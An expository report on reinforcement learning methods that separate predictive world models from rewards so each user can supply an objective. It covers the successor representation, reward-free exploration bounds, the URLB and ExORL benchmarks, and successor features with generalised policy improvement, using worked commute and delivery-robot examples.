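# Separating world models from rewards so that individuals can specify their own objectives

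## Predictions, rewards and the case for keeping them apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Ordinary training builds one objective into the agent. But much of what the agent has to learn concerns the consequences of its actions, which are the same no matter who sets the objective. An old idea is therefore to train the predictive part once and let each person supply the objective afterwards.

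The predictive part is often called a "world model", though Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term has no settled meaning. In the broad sense, it covers any learned predictor of what follows from actions, and in the narrow sense, only one that a planner can step forward one imagined move at a time. Zhu's notation already shows the separation, since the rule for the next state depends on the current state, the action and the environment, but not on the task. The task enters through the reward function and the policy, which is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

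### A commute

Suppose a driverless car takes people to work. Its *state* is its location, which can be home, the café or the office. At home it has two possible *actions*, taking the café road or taking the bypass. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, such as "always take the café road". A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and each passenger has a different one. Ines gives the café 8 and the office 1. Karl, who hates stopping at the café, gives it −4 and the office 4. Both give home 0. The *discount factor*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.5 a reward two steps away counts for a quarter as much. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward a passenger can expect from that state onward if the car follows the policy.

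Many agents, called model-free, learn only values. In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) use a commute to show what these agents lose. One route has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. A traveller who is in a hurry and not hungry gives these weights of −1.5, 1 and 0, so the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) = −3. A model-free agent stores only the −3. On a hungry day, the weight on food rises to 1 and the route is worth 2, but the agent can't calculate this without the route's length and ratings, so it has to learn again.

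Rats seem to do better. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how the brain might store values, describes an experiment in which rats learned that one lever came with sugar water and another with unpleasantly salty water. Experimenters then gave them an injection that mimics severe salt deprivation. This changed how much the rats wanted the salt water, but not what they expected from the lever. They immediately responded positively to the salt lever, though they had never found salt pleasant before.

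In principle, a developer could easily prepare for every reward function in advance. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe listing all rewards up to some precision and learning the best policy for each. With three states and whole-number rewards from −10 to 10, the list has 9,261 entries. With a hundred states, it is far too long to work through, so a practical method has to exploit what the entries share.

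### One set of visits, two passengers

Fix the policy "always take the café road". Half the time the café's car park is full and the car drives straight on to the office. Otherwise it stops, and goes on to the office at the next step. Once at the office it stays there. Write r(s) for the reward in state s, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the car passes through. The value of starting in s is then

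V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where E stands for the average over chance events such as the full car park.

Now sort the terms by place instead of by time. Whenever the car is at the café, the sum gains r(café) multiplied by the discount for that moment, so r(café) can come out in front of all the café terms together. What remains behind it is a discounted count of visits to the café, and no reward appears in that count. The same step for every other state gives

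V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′,

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of steps spent in s′ after a start in s, each step t counting γᵗ. The rearrangement is safe because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the sum converges.

Dayan (1993) introduced M, the *successor representation*, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan wanted a good way for a learner to generalise between places, on the principle that two states are alike when what follows them is alike. For this report, M matters because it does not include the reward.

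With γ = 0.5 and the car starting at home, home counts 1 for the starting step. The café counts 0.25, because the car is there at step one with probability ½ and that step has weight ½. If the car park is full, the car reaches the office at step one and stays, so the office counts ½ + ¼ + … = 1. If not, the car arrives a step later and the office counts ½. The average for the office is 0.75.

| Start | Visits to home | Visits to café | Visits to office | Value for Ines | Value for Karl |
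|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Café | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Office | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

For Ines, starting at home, the value is (0.25 × 8) + (0.75 × 1) = 2.75. For Karl it is (0.25 × −4) + (0.75 × 4) = 2. The three columns of visits serve them both, and a third passenger would add only a few multiplications. (Each row of visits sums to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, which is a useful check on an implementation. Touati and colleagues start the count at the next state and not the current one, so their formulas differ from these by a step.)

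An agent can obtain M in two ways, neither of which requires a reward. It can compute M from T, the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, using M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Or it can learn M from experience without T. After each move from s to s′, it shifts row s of M a little towards the sum of one visit to s and γ times row s′.

M still contains one preference, the discount factor γ. A passenger more patient than the designers assumed cannot correct this by changing r. With a table this small, one can invert M, recover T and recompute M with another γ, but there is no similarly clean way to recover T from a large learned approximation of M.

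### Scoring a policy is not finding one

Karl would do better to take the bypass than the café road. Under the policy "always take the bypass", the discounted visits from home are 1 to home, 0 to the café and 1 to the office, which is worth 4 to Karl and 1 to Ines. The table above correctly gives Karl's value as 2 under the policy it evaluates, but the values from home don't show that another policy would give him 4. The visits are calculated for one policy, so the identity can evaluate that policy for any reward, but it doesn't find the best policy for that reward.

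*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that agents learn much faster when they reuse successor features, which track totals of chosen quantities instead of visits to states. But it also reports that what the agent learns still depends on the policy it learned under. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists as a limitation that successor features do not directly yield the optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward. Computing a table of visits for every policy is not feasible either, because even a grid of 104 squares with four moves per square has 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, more than 10⁶².

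This does more harm the further the new objective is from the old behaviour. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows a success and a failure in simulated grid mazes modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one maze, the agent wandered at random and learned M for random wandering. The experimenters then repeatedly placed it on a rewarded square, without letting it walk there. On the first test it took the shortest path, because even a random walker visits the reward sooner from nearby squares. In another maze, the agent first made many trips to a reward and learned a habit of moving away from one corner. A larger reward then appeared in that corner. The agent learned of it but still headed for the smaller one, because under its old habit the expected number of visits to the corner from its starting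 point was zero. No parameter setting fixed this, but planning with a one-step model did.

An agent with a stored M failed in a different way when the experimenters blocked a corridor. It corrected the row for the square beside the barrier but left every row further back out of date, whereas a one-step model needs only the local correction. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends separating predictions from rewards because only the part that changed needs relearning. That is true, but M is a large part to relearn. The successor representation therefore makes it easier to adapt to new rewards, but harder to adapt to changes in the environment.

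*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent trained directly to reach whatever goal it receives still learns to predict its environment. The paper considers an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward, and an agent that can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible. If we offer the agent either-or goals and record which option it pursues, we can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). When P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.11. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed world, and it gives no useful bound for agents that look only one step ahead. It shows that the policy contains the information. Supporters of separation might also want that information to sit in a separate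 module that somebody could take out, inspect and hand to the next user, but the theorem does not establish this.

### Without rewards, or with invented ones

These systems differ in how they train because scoring a policy is different from finding a good one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls a method *reward-free* if its learning target depends on a policy but not on any reward. Learning M for the café road is reward-free. With such a method, the hard part, searching through policies for a good one, still has to be done when Karl gets in.

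The alternative is for the developer to draw reward functions at random during training and have the agent learn good behaviour for each, in the hope that Karl's real reward will resemble some of them. Di Ventura and colleagues call this *pseudo reward-free*. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) describes one such method. It compresses samples of a reward function, which are pairs of a state and its reward, into a short list of numbers, and trains one policy that takes the list as an input. The training rewards were a mixture of rewards for reaching particular goals, linear functions of the state, and the outputs of random neural networks. After training, a new user supplies samples of the real reward, and the policy acts immediately.

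Invented rewards still shape what an agent learns. They contain no information about Karl, but somebody chose their distribution, and the agent will be better at objectives that are common in it. The literature blurs this point because "reward-free" often describes only the data. An agent can learn from recorded trips that carry no scores and still be trained to maximise invented rewards. Forward-backward representations, among the most successful methods in this field, are trained this way.

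Information about the real objective can also leak into training that is meant to exclude it. Touati and colleagues note a dispute over several "unsupervised" methods that were trained with a signal marking the end of an episode. In some common test environments, that signal correlates directly with the later task. This would happen, for example, if an episode ended when the robot fell over and the task was to stay upright. Without the signal, the methods' results dropped sharply.

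### Four questions for any such system

A developer who offers each person their own objective can fail in several ways, and it helps to consider them separately. The system may be unable to express the person's objective, it may pursue that objective poorly, something else may also steer its behaviour, or each new person may require too many resources.

Sometimes no reward based on the current state and choice can express what a person wants, so the problem arises before any learning starts. Suppose a passenger wants the car to take the same road out in the morning and back in the evening, either the café road or the bypass. Suppose too that the roads take equally long and that the state does not record which one the car took in the morning. If each choice of road earns a reward, a day's total is the morning reward plus the evening reward. The totals for the two matching days add up to the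 same sum as the totals for the two mixed days, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The matching days therefore cannot both score higher than the mixed ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that each of the three ways of stating a task that it considers allows tasks that no such reward can express. Adding the morning's road to the state would solve the passenger's problem, but the developer would have to think of it before training the predictive model.

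Touati and colleagues set a fair standard for competence, which is that the policy should perform nearly as well as one that ordinary reinforcement learning produces from the same data after someone labels it with the person's reward. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the shortfall by the sum of three errors, which come from misrepresenting the reward, learning the predictions imperfectly, and searching incompletely for the policy. In their small grid world, methods that removed one of these errors by design had about the same total error as the other methods.

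That bound measures lost value only by the stated reward, so it cannot show whether something else influences the behaviour. If two bypasses are equally good for Karl and one runs past a school, the bound is zero for both. The choice between them then comes from the recorded trips, the invented rewards or an accident of tie-breaking, rather than from Karl. Preferences that enter in this way are called *value leakage*, and they can be present even when the behaviour scores highly on the stated objective.

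The computation needed to serve a new person's objective ranges from a full retraining to a single calculation. Touati and colleagues reserve the name *zero-shot reinforcement learning* for systems that produce a policy for a new reward with no further learning or planning. Di Ventura and colleagues find that definition vague about computation, and propose that in its strictest form the computation should not grow with the number of behaviours the model holds. Both definitions assume that the person can supply a reward function, or at least a set of scored examples, but often nobody can. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies controllers that developers pretrain without task rewards and users then prompt, and considers the case where the reward exists only as a user's reactions. The controller then has to try different behaviours to learn what the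 person wants, so a passenger, for example, has to sit through some unwanted rides.

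## Gathering experience without a reward

If every trip in the driverless car's data took the café road, nobody can work out from that data how long the bypass takes. An agent that knows its reward can concentrate on places where the reward might be high. But a developer who wants to serve Ines, Karl and passengers who have not signed up yet must choose what the car should try before anybody has said what the trips are for.

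A car that gathers experience by driving at random may not get far. Suppose a village lies twenty junctions away, each junction offers two roads, and every wrong turn leads back home. A car that chooses by coin flip reaches the village about once in a million attempts.

### Explore first, plan later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem precisely. The agent first acts for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and records states and actions but no rewards. Exploration then stops, and the agent receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step. It must use only its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is at most ε below the best possible. The same records must be sufficient for every reward function, even one that an adversary designs.

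The algorithm explores by creating its own rewards. For each state s and step h, it sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on that reward to produce policies that are good at reaching s. To collect data, the agent repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and follows it for an episode, trying a random action when it reaches the target step. It then estimates transition probabilities by counting. If the car took the bypass 200 times and met a jam on 50 of those trips, the estimated probability of a jam is ¼. Any standard planning method can use these estimates once someone specifies a reward.

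Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never see them often enough. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with a probability of at least δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. There are at most SH pairs of state and step, the agent reaches each ignored pair with probability below δ, and it can lose at most H in reward afterwards. The total loss from ignoring these pairs is therefore below SH × δ × H = ε/2.

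For the other states, the data have a property that makes the word *coverage* exact. With A actions available, if some policy reaches a state and takes a certain action there with probability P, the same event has a probability of at least P/(2SAH) in the data. The number of episodes that the whole procedure needs is at most a constant times

H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε, with ι = log(SAH/(pε)),

where p is the permitted chance of failure. The first term pays for estimating the transitions. It contains 1/ε² because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving ε takes four times the data. It contains A because the agent has to try every action, and a high power of H because small errors add up over a long episode. The second term pays for learning the policies that reach each state, and it matters less as ε gets smaller.

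For a town with three places, two actions, ten steps and ε = 1, the first term is 1.8 million episodes, before constants and logarithms, which is impractical for learning about three places. The bound covers the worst possible town, so it is more useful for showing what increases the number of episodes needed than for deciding how many to run.

### The price of an unknown objective

The bound has a factor of S² because the objective is unknown, whereas learning for one known reward requires only a single factor of S. With a known reward, the agent only needs to estimate the average value of what follows each action, but with an unknown reward it needs the whole distribution over next states, accurate enough to avoid serious errors under any reward chosen later. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic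 and Reward-Free Exploration*, raised the lower bound to S²AH³/ε² for worlds where the effect of an action can change from step to step, which matches the best known algorithm up to logarithmic factors.

Developers often have partial knowledge of the objectives in advance. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) assumes a list of M objectives that the agent may consult while it explores. The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate for each objective and spends more episodes on those where the two estimates differ most. All the objectives share one model of the transitions, so an episode spent on one objective also improves the estimates for the others.

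| Known before exploration | Episodes, without constants and other logarithms | Cost relative to one objective, with 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| One objective | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| A list of M objectives | SAH³ log M/ε² | about 7 for M = 1,000, about 14 for M = 1,000,000 |
| Nothing | S²AH³/ε² | 1,000 |

Asking future users what they might want is therefore very useful, even if the list of objectives becomes very long. But the guarantee applies only to objectives on the list, so a passenger nobody asked must rely on the experience gathered for other passengers' objectives.

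### Substitutes for a reward

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so an agent cannot list every state and visit each one. Practitioners instead give the agent an *intrinsic reward*, which it computes from its own experience. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into three families by whether they reward prediction errors, varied data or distinct skills.

In the simplest version of the first family, the agent trains a model to predict the next state and receives the prediction error as its reward. The agent goes where the model predicts badly, the model improves there, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. This doesn't work well for random events, because their prediction error never disappears. The café's car park is full half the time, at random, so the car may keep going back. One remedy is to train several models and reward the agent for their disagreement,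 which disappears once they all put the chance at one half. Another remedy, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the output of a fixed random network. The trained network copies well for familiar states and badly for new ones, so its error measures novelty.

The second family maximises *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its visits across states. Two methods in this family, APT and ProtoRL, reward the agent for being far from its nearest neighbours among past states. APT compares the current state with a random sample of past states, and ProtoRL compares it with the centres of clusters. The result depends on how the developer measures distance. For example, if the car's state includes the radio station, changing stations adds to the distance.

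Entropy also has some theoretical support. Jin and colleagues show that a policy with exactly maximal entropy would have a coverage property similar to that of their own method, but that finding one with the existing algorithm takes a number of episodes that grows with the fifth power of the number of states. Ridel and Cohen start from a related quantity, the sum of the logarithms of all visit probabilities. This sum falls towards minus infinity if any action in any state goes untried, so maximising it forces the agent to try them all.

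Skill discovery, the third family of methods, gives the agent a random label at the start and trains a classifier to predict the label from the states that follow. The agent receives a reward when the classifier is correct, so it learns to behave differently under different labels. These behaviours may not be useful, because a classifier can easily distinguish between two slightly different poses of a robot standing still.

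A developer can also reuse logged behaviour. A recorded trip shows what followed from each action, whatever the driver wanted, so the developer can attach new rewards to it later. *BFM-Zero* (2025) combines reward-free practice in a simulator with recordings of motion. During training, a second network compares the robot's behaviour with the recordings and pushes the robot to stay close to them. This prevents many useless movements, but it also favours the movements that people chose to record.

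### What two benchmarks showed

*URLB* (2021) was the first common test of these methods. It had twelve tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Agents using eight different methods practised for up to two million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn each task. Laskin and colleagues defined 100% as the score of an agent that had trained on the task itself for two million steps. The best methods reached 40–70%, and skill discovery scored lower than the other two families. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer practice either failed to improve the result or made it worse.

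A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported that a method that learns a world model achieved near-optimal scores from camera images. It also noted that the environment hardly changes between practice and test, which makes the benchmark easier for such a method.

*URLB* tested the policy learned during practice, but the data collected matter more for a shared predictive model. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested the data in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. In their benchmark, ExORL, an explorer first collects data without a reward, usually a million moves. The experimenters then label every move with the reward for some task. Finally, a learning algorithm trains on the labelled data with no further access to the environment. The study compared the eight *URLB* methods and purely random actions as explorers.

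On the walker, they also compared exploratory data with the records of an agent that had learned to stand. The exploratory data gave scores 106% higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. One exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking. The methods representing the three families did about equally well here, and all were much better than random actions, so the weakness of skill discovery in *URLB* did not carry over to the data it collected.

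On the robot arm, by contrast, random actions beat every exploration method. The exploration methods drove the arm into positions outside its workspace, while random actions kept the hand near the start, where the tasks were. Broad exploration wastes data on places that no objective needs, and identifying those places requires knowing the objectives.

### Exploring with the model being trained

In both benchmarks, exploration does not depend on which shared model will later use the data. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, argue that exploration should depend on the model. They work with forward-backward representations, in which a list of numbers called a *task vector* represents an objective and selects a policy. They train several copies of the part that predicts a policy's future, find the task vector whose value the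 copies disagree about most, and have the agent follow the policy it selects. In simulated control tasks, this method needed considerably less data than other exploration methods.

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí et al., 2026) applied the same kind of model to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Large collections of recorded motion exist for humanoids but not for robots like this one, so it had to generate its own data in simulation. When it explored with random task vectors, the data became steadily less varied and the robot dragged its feet. A penalty for foot-dragging and jerky movement improved the gait but reduced exploration further, probably because a robot that stands still incurs almost no penalty.

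The algorithm sends the robot back to states it has rarely visited. A density model estimates how common each recorded state is. The algorithm then draws a recorded state, with a weight proportional to 1/density², and makes it the next goal. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, a state in a region one tenth as dense gets a hundred times the weight. The algorithm chooses 80% of the robot's exploratory behaviours this way and the rest at random. For speed tasks, the density model uses only forward and sideways velocity. The experimenters also discard states in which the robot tilts by more than 21.5°, since a falling robot reaches rare speeds without walking.

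On 17 velocity-tracking tasks with five random seeds, the method had the best average of the exploration strategies compared. Most of the advantage came from high speeds, which the other strategies had seldom explored. On a separate set of tasks about body orientation, it did better at large angles but worse than simpler strategies at small ones, probably because it explored mostly extremes. So a person who wants something ordinary can get worse results when exploration favours unusual behaviour. The policies worked on the physical robot without further training, including when it walked forward with its body pitched at 15°.

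Exploration can also continue after training, guided only by a user's reactions. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of basic features φ, the measured quantities that make up objectives. The agent estimates the user's weights from the reactions so far. It then picks the task vector with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for features it has rarely encountered. It computes the bonus from a matrix V = λI + Σφφᵀ, where the sum is over the states visited and λ is a small constant. If each feature marks one district of a town, V counts the visits to each district.

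On a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100–150 reactions. Rating every square once would take only 81 scores, so the method is useful mainly for people who can react to an outcome but cannot score it in advance. The agent also explores only the differences its features capture. When the features were districts, it visited the districts efficiently but had no reason to go into their far corners.

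### Checking coverage before training

A developer can look for gaps in the data before training the shared model. The basic check takes how often a desired policy would choose an action in a given state and divides it by how often that action appears in the data for that state. Suppose the log holds 1,000 departures from home, 990 by the café road and 10 by the bypass. For Ines, who wants the café road, the ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1. For Karl, who wants the bypass, it is 1/0.01 = 100. If the bypass jams on half of all days, an estimate of that chance from ten trips has a standard error of about 0.16, while an estimate of the chance of a full car park from the 990 café trips has a standard error of about 0.016.

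*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating such ratios before deployment and holding a policy back when they are poor. If the data never contain what the policy needs, the ratio is infinite and no amount of data of the same kind guarantees an improvement. For systems built on features, Steier suggests *leverage scores*, which a developer can compute as φᵀV⁻¹φ with the matrix V above. With districts as features, the score after n visits is 1/(λ + n), so it is close to zero for a busy district and 1/λ for an unvisited one. The scores do not detect gaps in the data within a district.

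Both checks need some idea of which policies people will want. A more direct test, borrowed from ExORL, is to label the data with a range of trial objectives and train an ordinary agent on each. The range should include difficult objectives. Yarats and colleagues had a simulated cheetah collect data while pursuing both a reward for running forward and a bonus for exploring. An agent trained on that data still failed to learn to run backward, because running backward passes through very different states from running forward.

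An undetected gap in the data affects people unequally. A learner that doesn't adjust its estimates for scarce data may send Karl down the bypass based on ten trips. One that subtracts a penalty wherever data are scarce may keep him on the café road, the route Ines would have chosen, even though the system received his objective correctly. Some training methods cope better with thin data, as Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, but they cannot supply data about a road that nobody has driven. To serve Karl, the log needs more trips on the bypass, but these need not make up most of it. When Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory data into the records of an agent trained on a single task, keeping the total size fixed, a share of 25% served new tasks almost as well as 100%.

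## Successor features: storing what a policy leads to

Once a log covers what people may want, a developer has to turn it into predictions. The successor representation M stores an expected number of visits to every state. This is practical for a car with three locations, but not for a delivery robot whose position, speed and battery charge vary continuously. *Successor features* instead store the expected totals of a few chosen quantities, so their number does not grow with the number of states.

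### From visits to totals

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* starts from the assumption that each person's reward for a step is a weighted sum:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

Here the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The list φ holds the basic features, which are the same for everyone, and w holds one person's weights. The dot means we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Suppose φ counts parcels delivered and noise events, such as a slammed gate. With w = (1, −0.2), a step with one parcel and two noise events has a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

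The successor features ψ of a policy π are the discounted totals of φ that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ],

where φ₁ is the feature list for the first step, φ₂ for the second, and so on. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, as r(café) did for the car. This gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

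where Q, the *action value*, is the expected discounted reward for taking a first and then following π. If each feature marks one possible transition between states, ψ counts discounted transitions, which is M in finer detail.

The totals also satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation, so the robot can learn them one step at a time:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′)) ].

Suppose γ = 0.9, action a delivers one parcel with two noise events, and the totals from the next state onward are (10, 6.67). Then ψ(s, a) = (1, 2) + 0.9 × (10, 6.67) = (10, 8). Ordinary values satisfy the same equation with a reward in place of φ, so any algorithm that learns values can learn ψ. The log can come from a different policy, because the algorithm takes only φ and s′ from the log and gets the next action from the policy it is evaluating. However, the log must contain the actions that this policy would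 take.

### Choosing among stored policies

Suppose the robot has stored ψ for two policies. Noor, who runs a shop and mostly wants deliveries, has the weights (1, −0.2). Tomas, who sleeps during the day, has the weights (1, −1). In one state, the stored entries are as follows.

| Policy followed afterwards | First action | Parcels | Noise events | Value for Noor | Value for Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
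| 1 | a | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 1 | b | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | a | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| 2 | b | 5 | 1 | 4.8 | 4 |

The robot takes the action with the highest value in a person's column. Noor gets action a, since 8.4 is higher than 6, the highest value for b. Tomas gets action b, since 4 is higher than 3. For someone who gives parcels a weight of 1, the choice switches from a to b when the penalty for a noise event reaches 5/7, or about 0.71.

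Vera, a third user, cares about battery wear. No feature records it, so no weights can make the robot prefer the gentler action, even if b causes half the wear of a. If Vera scores some example trips and software fits weights to the scores, the software will attribute the wear to parcels or noise, whichever happened to accompany it. The robot may then become quieter without sparing the battery. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* lists among the method's main limitations that predefined features can miss important aspects of the environment. Adding battery wear later requires learning a new entry of ψ for every stored policy, which is possible only if the log recorded the battery.

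The rule that served Noor and Tomas is *generalised policy improvement*, or GPI:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w,

where i runs over the stored policies. The robot applies the rule again in every state, so it may switch from one stored policy to another along the way. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this with their commuter, who now gives distance, coffee and food the weights −1.5, 1 and 1. The commuter knows three routes and sets out on the best of them, which passes café A. At café A, another known route, which continues to café B, scores higher. The resulting trip through both cafés is the best one available, although no stored policy follows it from the start. But if no stored policy had contained the link from A to B, GPI would not have found this trip.

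Switching in this way never does worse than sticking to a stored policy, provided the stored values are exact. Qmax(s, a) is the highest value that any stored policy gives action a in state s. Suppose the robot takes a and reaches s′. The action that stored policy i prefers in s′ has a value under policy i no higher than that action's Qmax. GPI picks the action with the highest Qmax, so the robot can expect at least as much as from policy i, even if it follows a single stored policy after that action. The same argument applies at the next step, so applying the rule again cannot lower the expected total. As the number of GPI steps grows, the discounted remainder shrinks to zero, leaving the value of using GPI throughout. So Q under GPI is at least maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) for every state and action.

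If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Overestimates are the main danger because the rule picks the maximum, so it tends to pick them. The algorithm in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* guards against this by continuing to update whichever stored ψ determined the action.

GPI can help even with one stored policy. If the car's table for "always take the café road" also has an entry for each first action, the entry for the bypass gives a value of 4 for Karl, and the car takes the bypass. This works because Karl needs only one departure from the stored policy. GPI can miss a better plan that needs two unusual decisions in a row, because the first may show no benefit under any stored policy.

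### How far the guarantee reaches

Doing at least as well as the stored policies is not worth much if they are all bad for the person. A second theorem in the same paper therefore compares GPI with the best possible policy. Suppose each stored policy j is optimal for some weights wⱼ. For a person with weights w, the shortfall is bounded by

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

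where Q* is the best achievable value, φmax is the greatest length that the feature list can have in one step, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights.

The bound comes from the difference between the person's reward and the reward that policy j was trained on. This difference is at most φmax × ‖w − wⱼ‖ in any single step, and at most that amount divided by 1 − γ over the whole discounted future. The bound has a factor of 2 because the best achievable value may be that much higher under w than under wⱼ, and policy j may also earn that much less. Apart from the errors in ψ, GPI does at least as well as policy j, so the same bound applies to it.

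For Noor, suppose policy 1 is optimal for the weights (1, 0), γ is 0.9, and the robot can deliver at most one parcel and cause at most two noise events per step. Then φmax = √5, the distance is 0.2, and the bound is 20 × 2.24 × 0.2, or about 8.9, even with perfect estimates. But with at most one parcel per step, Noor's return can never exceed 10, and Noor already expects 8.4, so the shortfall is at most 1.6. The bound is much too loose to show that the robot serves Noor well.

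It is more useful for deciding which policies to store. The paper suggests adding a policy only when its weights are further than some threshold from those of every stored policy, and overwriting the nearest policy when memory runs out. Multiplying all of a person's weights by ten changes these distances but not the best behaviour, so a developer should first rescale the weights to a common length.

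The bound covers only people whose reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends it to everyone else by adding a term for the largest gap between the real reward and the weighted sum used to approximate it. For Vera, storing more policies would reduce the distance between weights but not this gap.

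Both theorems assume that only the reward changes. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies fixed dynamics and a single decision maker as premises of the method. If two delivery robots share a corridor and both switch policies, each robot's ψ describes a world in which the other still behaves as before. Nikulski and Jonsson (2026) addressed changes in the environment in *Robust Successor Features*. They derived a version of the GPI bound that weakens as the transition probabilities move away from those in training, and reduces to the usual bound when the probabilities are the same.

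GPI did much better in experiments than a worst-case bound would suggest. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* tested it in a simulated building with four rooms and three kinds of object. The agent faced 250 tasks in a row, each with new random weights between −1 and 1 for the objects. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which itself earned about twice as much as an agent that learned each task from scratch.

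The paper also describes training a simulated arm to reach four targets and testing it on eight others. The arm got better at reaching the eight as it practised on the four. But the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the developers had already built the test objectives into φ. The experiment therefore shows that a few policies can serve new weights, but not that a system can serve an objective its developers did not foresee.

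In a simpler grid world, Barreto and colleagues stored one policy that collected coffee and one that collected food. GPI immediately produced reasonable behaviour on a new task, collecting coffee while avoiding food, although neither stored policy had ever avoided anything. An agent trained on this task from scratch performed much worse at first but eventually did better than GPI. GPI therefore gives a new user a good start, and further training can improve on it if the user can wait.

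### One model for every set of weights

With more than a few features, storing a policy for every set of weights becomes as impractical as preparing for every reward function in advance.

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) replaced the collection with a single neural network, ψ(s, a, z). The extra input z is a list of weights that identifies the policy optimal for those weights. The value of that policy to a person with weights w is ψ(s, a, z) · w. Since z and w are separate, the robot can work out what Tomas's policy would be worth to Noor by setting z = (1, −1) and w = (1, −0.2).

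Each training step starts with a recorded transition from s to s′ and its features φ. The algorithm draws a random z and finds the action a′ for which ψ(s′, a′, z) · z is highest. It then moves ψ(s, a, z) a little towards φ + γψ(s′, a′, z), and can repeat this on the same transition with other values of z. The network therefore learns policies that the robot has never followed, for weights that no user has yet supplied. Di Ventura and colleagues class the method as pseudo reward-free because each z stands for an invented reward.

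When a new user arrives, the robot can set z = w and take the action with the highest value of ψ(s, a, w) · w, or it can apply GPI to any set of values of z. Setting z = w makes the distance between weights in the bound zero, but the network may be inaccurate if w is unlike the weights it was trained on. The network is more accurate for the training weights themselves, though the resulting policies may suit the user less well.

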